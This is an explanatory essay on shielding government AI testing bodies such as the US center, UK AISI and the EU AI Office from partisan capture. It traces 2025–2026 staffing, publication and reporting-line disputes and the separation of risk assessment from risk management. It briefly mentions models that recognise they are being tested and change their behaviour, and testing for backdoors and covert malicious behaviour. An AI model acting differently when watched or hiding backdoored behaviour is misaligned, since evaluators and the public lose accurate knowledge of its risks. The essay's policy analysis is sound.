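# Protecting AI Safety Institutions from Partisan Capture

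## What partisan capture means and which institutions it concerns

An AI safety institution is a public body, or a body with a public mandate, that tests AI models for serious risks and reports what it finds. Britain opened one in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same month. A year later, an international network of such bodies began work with ten founding members. The American and British institutions both sit inside a government department, under a politician who belongs to a party. This puts them at risk of partisan capture, which is the control of an institution's findings, staff or publications for the advantage of a party or its allies.

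Few people outside a handful of companies can examine an advanced model before its release. Ministers, buyers and the public therefore have little besides the safety institution's findings to check the company's claims against. Those findings lose most of their value if people suspect that they depend on who won the last election.

### How an institution tests a model

Private companies build most frontier models, which are those at or near the most capable level that exists at the time, so a government tester who wants to examine one before release usually needs the company's consent. In August 2024 the US institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and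 xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. They do so because testers can learn little about what a model could do from a public version that refuses dangerous requests.

Reich, a political philosopher, worked at the US institute from April 2024 to January 2025 on loan from Stanford University. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), he argued that companies agree to official testing because it serves their own interest. They can claim that someone else checks their work, and the testing may help protect them from liability if something goes badly wrong.

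An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can or will do. Some evaluations resemble written exams, with questions on subjects such as virology or chemistry. In others, the model attempts a task, such as breaking into a mock computer network, and testers record how far it gets. Scoring a task is harder than it looks. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out many steps without a human prompt at each one), gave an example in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press news story from November 2026. An agent may book the right flight but make a huge mistake along the way, which a check of the final booking would miss. Testers also use held-out tests, which contain material kept from developers and the public so that nobody can prepare for it. They must also account for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition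 that it is being tested, which may change its behavior.

The institution draws a finding, its formal conclusion about a model, from the raw results. In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published a finding on models that anyone can download. Two recent models of this kind performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. To reach this finding, people had to choose the tasks and the models for comparison, and decide how close two results must be to count as similar. These are ordinary scientific judgments, but a determined official could use them to sway the result.

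Companies use the findings to fix weaknesses before release, and policymakers use them to learn what is coming. Government buyers are a newer audience. According to NIST, the US center has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation during procurement.

All of this work is risk assessment, which means estimating what a model can do, how likely harm is and how uncertain the estimate is. Risk management is deciding what to do about an assessed risk, including which risks to accept. A threshold connects the two. It is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, that triggers a specified consequence. The US institute kept to assessment. Reich said its job was to inform policymakers. Its staff were careful to say that it was not a safety certification agency, because they tested for a narrow range of dangers and had no view on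 a model's ordinary uses.

### The US center, UK AISI and the EU AI Office

The testing body in the US Commerce Department (the US center, for short) has had three names. In 2023 the Biden administration got leading developers to promise to open unreleased models for testing. An executive order followed in October, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute at the first international AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The administration placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency. Congress had neither authorized nor funded it, so the founders relied on what Reich called "couch change" from the department's budget. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The latest name follows from a presidential order of September 2026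 that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By 12 October, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the body had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

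The US center cannot compel companies to do anything. Its mandate, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, provides for voluntary agreements and standards, and a developer that declines to hand over a model faces no penalty from the center. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 did not change this. In it, he asks agencies for a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they share it with other trusted partners, and he rules out reading the framework as a licensing requirement. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill in November to make reviews mandatory, but as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains, developers would have to open their models to the National Security Agency, not the center.

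The center's parent, the Commerce Department, has more power over companies than the center does. In June 2026 the department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). A company deciding whether to accept a voluntary test from the center may well take the department's power into account.

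UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It too relies on goodwill. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether it would gain binding regulatory functions, the minister described it as a research body and left most regulation to existing regulators (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts press reports that, a year later, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, but Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, conceded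 that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The episode shows how fragile goodwill can be, and it complicates the usual picture of capture because the pressure came from a foreign government.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which set it up in early 2024. Unlike the other two, it helps enforce a law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets the Commission demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, require access for an evaluation and impose fines, and the office does much of that work. Reich used it as his example of the "coercive force" of government, in contrast to professional standards and norms. Capture of the office would do more damage because it both examines companies and helps punish them.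 Capture would probably also take a different form, because commissioners come from many national parties. Pressure from a member state or a trading partner seems more likely than control by one governing party.

### Telling capture from political direction

Suppose testers conclude that a new model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen, and the model's maker is a generous donor to the governing party. If a political appointee has the conclusion rewritten as "inconclusive" a month before an election, that is a clear case of partisan capture. Critics of the US center have a similar fear about its new reporting line to the White House. They told the Associated Press that the center's findings could be "altered or muted in deference to the tech industry". The AP story reports no instance of an altered finding.

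Industry capture occurs when an institution's work shifts toward the interests of the companies it examines, and it can happen without any politician's involvement. An institution that depends on voluntary access might soften a report to make sure it sees the next model. Private evaluators face a stronger temptation, since companies hire them and can drop them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is slightly too strong, because public institutions also evaluate models. When the company is also an ally of the party in power, industry capture and partisan capture become hard to tell apart, and the fear about the US center involves both.

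Political direction is open, lawful instruction by elected officials on an institution's priorities and on what follows from its findings. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, gave such instruction in February 2025, when he announced the AI Security Institute's new name, a team on criminal misuse and closer work with the national security services. He called the changes "the logical next step" in the announcement, which ADS Group carries in *UK AI Security Institute established*. His department also put a written statement before both Houses of Parliament. Because the decision was made openly, people who think it was wrong know who is responsible.

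A harder case arises when a new government changes an institution's priorities but leaves its findings alone. The June 2025 rebranding of the US AI Safety Institute comes close. Lutnick criticized his predecessors when he announced it, saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but FedScoop judged in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* that the body's primary role stayed more or less the same. By the definitions above, this was political direction, because he acted publicly and within his authority, and did not alter any findings.

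Still, an institution's priorities limit what it can find, and one told to ignore a danger will not report it. The US center's present mandate directs it to look for backdoors and covert, malicious behavior in the systems of foreign adversaries, and that clause does not mention American systems. The emphasis has a sound security reason, but it also makes an embarrassing discovery about an American product somewhat less likely. Whether such a choice becomes capture depends largely on whether officials set the priority before they knew what the tests would show, and whether they would apply it to a friendly company as readily as to a hostile one. Outsiders can sometimes establish both facts.

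### Complaints about the early institutes and about their successors

Supporters of the American changes hold that the original institute reflected the politics of the government that created it. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls the Biden administration's AI policies "overreaching and harmful" and recalls a 2025 order against federal use of models with "ideological biases or social agendas". *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an early 2025 essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, makes the argument more carefully. It argues that "AI safety" under Biden covered everything from algorithmic bias and misinformation to human extinction, and that a term that broad made coherent policy impossible and the whole subject partisan. In its view, when Google's Gemini model produced pictures of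 Black Founding Fathers, critics could fairly trace the absurdity back to "AI safety policy".

The same essay then largely clears the institute. Its author knew of no institute document that he would call "woke", and he attributed the interest in bias and misinformation to NIST, the institute's parent agency. His view carries some weight because he opposed Biden's policies. He wanted the government to keep the institute and increase its funding.

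Another version of the complaint concerns effective altruism, a movement rather than a party, which tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Much of the early work on catastrophic AI risk grew up around it. Speaking to AI safety researchers near San Francisco, Reich remarked on how many local organizations had ties to the movement or to Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to it. The Hyperdimensional essay adds that people worried about catastrophe made up most of the institute's staff, and that the AI safety community focuses on certain risks and almost entirely ignores others. This complaint is almost the opposite of the one about bias, since it objects to a view of danger that is too narrow rather than too wide. It is also harder to dismiss, because experts who share a background can agree on what to measure without noticing that they have made a choice, although their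 shared background does not make any particular measurement wrong.

Critics of the later changes think that politics has displaced safety. In Britain they objected mainly to what the government removed from the mandate. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes one critic as saying that the government had "explicitly cut out" any attention to bias and risked leaving a range of harms unaddressed. In the United States, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that officials now frame model safety as a matter of national security, a framing that calls for executive discretion and secrecy and overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Such critics could also cite the dismissal of one director and a halt in published test reports during 2026.

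The defenders also have a case. Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, said its focus had been on security "from the start", as Sims reported in a trade magazine, and in March 2025 Reich saw nothing in the British change beyond branding. Some American work on bias continues. NIST dropped "Safety" from the name of its related industry consortium in May 2026, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists one on bias and limitations among the six remaining task groups. Some people also expect that a center closer to the president would gain prominence and perhaps money, which would help a body with $10 million a year.

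### Two ways to fail

The two sets of complaints point to opposite failures, and a design has to avoid both. The first is a body that says what the government wants. Its reassurances are worthless, because it would have issued them whatever the tests showed, and its warnings are little better once people suspect that it saves them for companies out of favor. The second is a body that answers to nobody. Its experts could decide which dangers matter and how much the public should give up to avoid them, and voters who disagreed would have no way to remove them. This can happen even if the body has no formal power, because a minister who cannot check a finding may have little choice but to follow it. The obvious remedies for one failure tend to make the other worse. For example, a rule that stops a president from firing an honest director also protects a director who is stubborn and wrong.

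## How political control reached the US testing center in 2025 and 2026

A designer who wants to keep party politics out of a safety institution's findings can identify where politics could affect them by tracing a single finding, from the hiring of the people who run the test to the decision that somebody bases on the result. At each step, the designer asks who could stop, change or ignore the finding, and whether that person would have to explain why. The US center is a useful case because it faced pressure, or something that looked like pressure, at nearly every step between early 2025 and late 2026.

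### Where pressure can enter

Before a test begins, people have appointed the institution's head, funded its work, written its mandate and negotiated its access to models. An official who can dismiss the head at will may make the whole staff cautious without giving an order. The funding pays for testers and computing time, the mandate determines which dangers the testers look for, and the access terms determine which models they see and in what condition.

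After a test, an official can delay the report, cut parts of it or keep it secret. Superiors who see a draft before it is final can also use their comments to press for changes. Finally, political interference can affect how the findings are used. Ministers may lawfully reject their testers' advice, but if they never have to disclose it, outsiders cannot tell whether they weighed the advice and rejected it or suppressed a warning.

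Elected governments normally control appointments, budgets and mandates, so a change in any of these is often ordinary political direction. Interference with a draft or publication is harder to defend because the result already exists. Pressure applied before a test is run is harder to detect, though, because a test that never happens leaves no original report to compare with a published one.

Either party can use these openings. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, says in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that the Biden administration tried to co-opt institutions like the center by imposing diversity initiatives from outside, and that future administrations may try again.

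### The staffing scare of February 2025

On 19 February 2025, a month after Trump returned to office, Axios and Bloomberg reported that his administration was about to fire as many as 500 of the roughly 3,400 people at NIST, the center's parent agency. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, explained that this could end the center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, because the cuts targeted workers still on probation, usually their first year in a federal job. The institute was so new that this included most of its staff. It was also losing its director, Elizabeth Kelly, who had announced her departure two weeks earlier, and NIST's own director had left at the start of the year.

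According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the institute kept testing under its new name and published an evaluation of a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Many people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI development instead.

The episode is weak evidence of capture. The administration was cutting probationary workers at many agencies, and length of service has nothing to do with AI. Three weeks earlier, at his confirmation hearing, Lutnick had praised NIST as "an essential hub of knowledge of the American government". Still, a young institution can lose most of its testers to a general cut, and a government that wanted to remove its staff could use the same rule to hide its motive.

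### Collin Burns's four days, April 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead the center. Within days it chose Chris Fall instead, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a story for the conservative news site The Daily Signal, gives the department's version, in which Burns was still completing the paperwork to join when the department selected Fall. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Other accounts describe a dismissal. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 analysis in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that the White House stepped in to remove him four days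 into the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic.

The change of plan is on the record, but the motive comes from press reports that the department has not endorsed. The reported motive is plausible because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had declared the company a supply chain risk.

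The department did not cite a conflict of interest to Mitchell as the reason for turning Burns down, though that could have been a legitimate one. A person who has just left a company should probably not judge its models, and a conflict-of-interest rule could have barred him from the post or from Anthropic's tests. But such a rule would normally apply before the offer, and it would have covered his time at OpenAI too. If the Post's account is right, the government removed a scientific director because it was quarreling with his former employer. The remaining staff could then reasonably infer that ties to a company out of favor might end their own careers. The next director would also have had a reason to avoid looking generous to Anthropic, whose models the center tests.

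### A missing web page, May 2026

When NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, it said the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It also said the center had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed to Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda. This is a documented case of a change in the center's mandate altering the terms of its access to models. The change was lawful and the department announced it openly, but did not say in the announcement how the terms had changed.

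Six days later the announcement was gone. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that the link led first to an error message and later to the center's general website. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately answered her questions. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer in July that its testing continued as before, so the agreements seem to have survived.

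The page disappeared during a dispute over who should test advanced models. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, described a sharp split over a plan to give intelligence agencies a larger part in evaluation, which one unnamed source called a "knife fight". Commerce officials were resisting a White House proposal to house an evaluation center within the intelligence community, according to the Post's reporting as relayed by Defense One (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* treats the page's disappearance as part of this conflict, which is a reasonable guess but only a guess. Officials could also have withdrawn the announcement because a coming executive order would soon make it out of date, but nobody has offered that explanation or any other.

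Taking down a press release makes it harder for outsiders to learn which companies have agreed to testing, even though it does not alter any findings. Outsiders are then less likely to notice when the center has nothing to report about one of those companies.

### The halt in publication, June 2026

The most serious event became public on 9 June, when The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the Journal's account, the officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and the pause was to last while the government implemented the executive order Trump had signed a week earlier. The center would continue evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

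The reported reason was officials' concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Mythos was so good at hacking that Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organizations. The concern is serious, because a detailed public account of what such a model can break into might help an attacker. But it more clearly supports withholding dangerous details than stopping every report.

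Rivalry between agencies may also have played a part. The Journal described the executive order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials complained that it assigned a new group to do work the center was already doing. In her quoted reply, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, calling the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort". The center's subsequent silence is easier to establish than the instruction. In November the Associated Press reported as fact that the center had stopped publishing its research.

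The first known objection from Congress came from Ted Budd, a senator from North Carolina and, like the president, a Republican. On 26 June he wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, asking them to let the center continue its work and "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published" (Budd, 2026). He accepted the security concern and praised the National Security Agency's expertise, but argued that open findings help other researchers and warn American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He cited the center's evaluations of DeepSeek from September 2025 and May 2026. Four days later his office made the request public in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

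Budd's examples are evidence against the simplest partisan explanation, that officials only wanted to bury embarrassing news. The halt, as reported, also covered reports that exposed weaknesses in Chinese models, even though those reports suited an administration that wanted to show American leadership. Officials who only wanted to avoid embarrassment would more likely have let the flattering reports continue. A complete halt suggests caution about secrets or a struggle over who controls the subject.

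Even so, the pause is damaging. If someone softened a finding after June, outsiders would have no published version in which to spot the change. The pause also had no reported calendar end date, so nobody had to justify extending it each month.

### Decisions taken without much help from the tests

In the same weeks, the center's findings could carry little weight even when it did its testing. The Commerce Department's June export restrictions on Anthropic covered two models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that the center appears to have tested one of them days before it went offline and that Fall was briefed on its capabilities, but that the evaluations seem to have had little influence. By Transformer's account, the outcome depended on a contest among people with influence over the president, including Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks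 and several business leaders.

Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) gives the Commerce Department a larger role. Lutnick was at the center of the confrontation, and his department's teams led the technical talks, which also involved the National Security Agency, Cairncross, the science office and the Treasury's chief information officer. One source thought a single technical problem would normally need far fewer agencies. Personal relations mattered too. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Wiles, a veteran political strategist who did not usually handle AI policy day to day, helped reopen contact with Anthropic after Bessent raised his concerns about Mythos and the financial sector.

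None of this proves capture. Export controls are a matter for elected officials, who have to weigh trade and diplomacy as well as test results, and no one in the government is legally required to follow the center's advice. But the public cannot see what that advice was. The officials could have acted the same way whether the testers had found the models safe enough to export or much too dangerous.

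Transformer compares the US center unfavorably with UK AISI. In documents describing their new models, OpenAI and Anthropic credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and the US center with none. That difference may reflect money and staff as much as politics. It may also understate the US center's contribution, because companies choose what to include and some of the American testing is classified.

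### An empty post and letters from Congress, July and August 2026

Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months in the job. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation to Axios and named Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, as acting head. Financial Express noted that the department gave no reason, but a Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment "was always intended to be temporary".

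The evidence on that claim is mixed. In April the department had described Fall to Mitchell as the center's "next Director", without the word "interim" or "acting". But *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall had been a senior adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce. A department that needs someone quickly often chooses a person already on its staff. No published account shows that anyone forced him out.

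The department expected to name a successor "in the coming weeks", but in early November the center still had no permanent head. Raman, who had taken office at NIST only on 30 June, was also serving as the center's acting head. An acting head is poorly placed to resist instructions from above, because the department can end the arrangement at any time by filling the post. A government can therefore gain influence over an institution by leaving its top post unfilled, whether or not it intends to.

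Congress asked more questions on August 3, when five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its policy on limiting access to advanced models. That dispute is related to the publication halt but separate from it. The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026) names the senators as Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly. It is hard to hold anyone responsible for a decision when questions about it have to go to six officials, and the senators addressed the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) to Lutnick, Bessent, Wiles, Kratsios, Cairncross and Secretary of State Marco Rubio.

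Ten days later Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick about the center. Khanna (2026) raised the removal of Burns, the lack of a permanent leader and the end of published information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) describes the last complaint as a gap in the center's latest output. The center may therefore have still published some assessments but left this subject out, which can be harder to notice than withholding a whole report.

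Khanna and the five senators belonged to the minority party, which could ask the administration for answers but could not force it to respond. Budd was in the majority, but he too had only sent a request.

### Closer to the White House, October and November 2026

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The force reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead, which could make a warning about an American model unwelcome.

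Eight days later, Reuters relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to co-manage the center.

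If that is accurate, the reporting line began to shift around April, the month Burns was removed and well before the publication halt. Cairncross would then have given the June instruction as a manager the responsible secretary had invited in, rather than as an outsider interfering in another department. This might also explain why Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied Lutnick. But nobody had announced the arrangement, so the public could not have known who was running the center.

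On 8 November, the Associated Press reported a looser arrangement than a transfer. Two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP did not name the office, and the White House did not respond to its specific questions about the center. Both stories rely on anonymous sources, although they are broadly consistent and come from different news organizations.

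The hope that closer political ties will bring the center influence and money is worth considering, especially after a summer in which its tests seemed to matter little. Britain offers some support for it. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of UK AISI, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer credits the institute with more influence across government than its American counterpart has. But Leung holds a known position, whereas with informal contact nobody can establish afterwards who saw a draft or what they asked the testers to change.

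It also ties the center to whoever holds a political office. Cairncross had been a longtime official of the Republican National Committee and worked for it during the 2024 election. Later in November the White House replaced him with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, according to a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. A person familiar with the change said that Trump supported it because Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Davies has a stronger technical background, but no rule required the White House to choose someone with one. The same story notes that Democrats will take control of Congress in January, which will let them demand documents about the June halt, and they will have their own partisan reasons to look for embarrassing ones.

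### The safeguard for each event

Under most of the safeguards below, the government could still have done what it did, but a named official would have had to do it in writing, with a reason and a date. That record alone would have settled much of what is still uncertain about these events.

| Event | Point of entry | Safeguard that would have applied |
|---|---|---|
| Reported plan to cut NIST's probationary staff, February 2025 | Money | A protected budget for testers, and notice to Congress before large cuts |
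| Removal of Collin Burns, April 2026 | Appointment | Conflict-of-interest checks before the offer, then a fixed term and dismissal only for stated cause |
| Renegotiated testing agreements, announced May 2026 | Mandate and access to models | Written political directions and a public summary of the terms of access |
| Removal of the announcement from the website, May 2026 | Access to models | A permanent public register of agreements, with a reason for each deletion |
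| Reported order to stop publishing, June 2026 | Publication | A deadline for publishing, with security exceptions that expire unless someone renews them in writing |
| Export decision with little apparent weight given to the tests, June 2026 | Use of the findings | A duty on the deciding official to record the finding and respond to it |
| Resignation of Chris Fall and the long vacancy, July 2026 onward | Appointment | A time limit on acting heads and a deputy with protected authority |
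| Letters from Budd in June and Khanna in August 2026 | Publication and appointment | A duty to answer the responsible committees, including their minority members |
| Reported move toward the White House, October and November 2026 | Reporting line | A published chain of command and a log of political contacts about individual findings |

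## Separating the measurement of risk from the decision about it

Requiring officials to record a finding and respond to it works only if people can distinguish the finding from the decision. Testers who write that a model is "too dangerous to release" have combined an estimate of what it can do with a judgment about how much danger the public should accept. A minister who disagrees with the judgment then has a reason to attack the estimate, and testers who want a particular decision have a reason to skew it. American agencies that regulated cancer-causing chemicals had similar trouble in the 1970s. In 1983 a scientific committee advised them to distinguish assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it, and many governments still follow that advice.

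### The Red Book

The standard form of the distinction between risk assessment and risk management comes from the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book. The council is the operating arm of the US National Academy of Sciences. Congress requested the study after bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances. The council's committee applied the distinction to health hazards and expected officials managing a risk to consider engineering, cost and politics as well as the assessment.

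The committee divided assessment into four steps. Assessors first establish whether a chemical causes a particular harm, a step called hazard identification. Second, they estimate how the probability of harm rises with the dose, and third, how much of the chemical people encounter. Fourth, they describe the overall risk, including its uncertainty.

AI testing fits these steps only roughly. Showing that a model without safeguards can help someone design a pathogen resembles hazard identification. Estimating how many people would get that help is closer to exposure assessment, and depends on whether the company publishes the model for anyone to download, sells access to it or limits it to selected customers. A capability test alone therefore does not give the probability of harm.

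At each step, assessors have to fill gaps in the evidence. For example, they may know how a large dose affects rats but need to estimate how a small dose affects people, and the answer can depend heavily on which mathematical model they pick. The committee accepted that such choices involve policy as well as science. It wanted agencies to settle them in advance in "inference guidelines", which state the method assessors will use when data are missing. An AI institution needs similar guidelines for using a model's score on laboratory questions to estimate what a novice could do in a real laboratory.

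The committee's best-known recommendation is that agencies maintain a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risk and deciding what to do about it. If people believe that a decision's economic or political effects influenced the science, the assessment loses credibility and the decision may lose legitimacy, even if the belief is false. But the committee declined to recommend putting assessors in a separate organization, which an industry council and a bill in the House of Representatives had both proposed. It had compared four federal agencies and found no clear advantage in any one structure, and moving the assessors would not produce better data. It argued that assessors need to know which options officials are considering, and that officials need to hear directly from assessors how weak the evidence is.

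That conclusion deserves some weight in the design of an AI institution, but not much. The National Research Council committee called any prediction about the effects of reorganization "unavoidably judgmental", and its main worry was poor communication. It was not considering a government that might stop its testers from publishing anything. Its point about data does apply to AI, because a new legal status would not help testers tell whether a model has recognized that it is being tested.

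The committee proposed procedures instead of a separate body. Before deciding whether to regulate, an agency would publish a full assessment that distinguished the scientific basis for its conclusions from the policy basis. Independent scientists would review the major assessments. The committee also advised agencies to write an assessment when they decided against strict limits and people seriously disputed the risk. This last recommendation matters for partisan capture because a government can favor an ally by doing nothing, and inaction usually leaves less of a written record than a ban.

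### What the later committees changed

By the 1990s, agencies had often done careful technical work and still failed to settle anything. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) attributes this partly to agencies answering the wrong question. In 1994 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finished a $6 million reassessment of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Its 96-page summary drew on an estimated $1 billion worth of research, yet scientists still disagreed about how dangerous the chemical was at low doses. Even agreement might not have helped much with a decision such as where to put a waste incinerator. An incinerator releases many chemicals besides dioxin, and its neighbors may care more about whether their town already has too many toxic sites.

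The committee wanted officials, experts and affected citizens to decide together at the start what the assessors should study. It described the process as a repeated exchange between analysis, which answers factual questions, and deliberation, in which people discuss what the questions should be. But it maintained that analysis cannot settle questions of value, such as whether losing one more wetland matters more than losing ten jobs.

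The timing of a risk assessment can matter as much as the choice of question. In East Liverpool, Ohio, some neighbors of a hazardous waste incinerator distrusted the entire assessment because the definitive analysis had to wait for test burns at the finished plant. They feared that by then so much money would have been spent that the government could not reject the project, whatever the tests showed. A government that first sees an AI model a few days before its launch is in much the same position.

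The 1996 approach has a drawback for a body that fears capture, because the "interested and affected parties" who help frame the questions would include the company that built the model and, quite possibly, its political allies. A later National Academies committee took up this problem in *Science and Decisions* (2009), a study for the EPA. It kept the Red Book's four steps but added a planning phase before them, in which officials and assessors identify the available options and agree on what information the assessment must provide. After the assessment, they check whether it helps them choose among the options, and return to planning if it does not. The committee insisted that none of this involvement should compromise the technical work, which assessors carry out under their own standards.

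A minister may properly ask an AI institution's testers what would change if the company sold access to a model but did not let people download it, but must not tell them which answer would be convenient. Because both could happen in the same meeting, someone should keep a written record of the question.

The 2009 committee also warned that chemical risk assessments took too long. Some major ones had taken more than ten years, and the one for the solvent trichloroethylene had been under way since the 1980s. AI companies replace their models within months, so tests that slow would never finish in time. The committee also found that assessors often left out chemicals that nobody had studied enough, so those chemicals carried no weight in the decision. AI assessors could likewise leave out dangers that no existing test measures.

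### The objection from the cost of errors

All three committees assumed that assessors can do most of their work without deciding what matters to society. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner had already argued that they cannot. No amount of evidence completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. A careful scientist would demand much stronger evidence for the first claim, solely because a mistake about the drug would be morally worse.

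Testers who must give a yes-or-no answer on whether a model gives real help with building a pathogen face the same choice about how much evidence to require. They will miss some dangers if they require near certainty before giving a warning, and hold back some harmless products if they warn on slight evidence. They cannot avoid this tradeoff, although they may make it without noticing. Statistical conventions can also hide it. The 1996 committee observed that the usual starting assumption of no effect puts the greater burden of proof on people who want to restrict a hazardous activity.

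Rudner anticipated the objection that scientists could report a probability and let somebody else decide whether it is high enough. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.30 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.30, and so has still judged some evidence to be sufficient. Many philosophers find this answer weak, because a person can be 30 percent confident of something without accepting a hypothesis about that confidence. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with these critics but defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Her defense depends partly on the format in which advisers have to communicate. A tester who is unsure whether a probability is 0.25 or 0.40, and whose form offers only "low", "medium" and "high", has to choose one, and it is natural to consider which mistake would do more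 harm.

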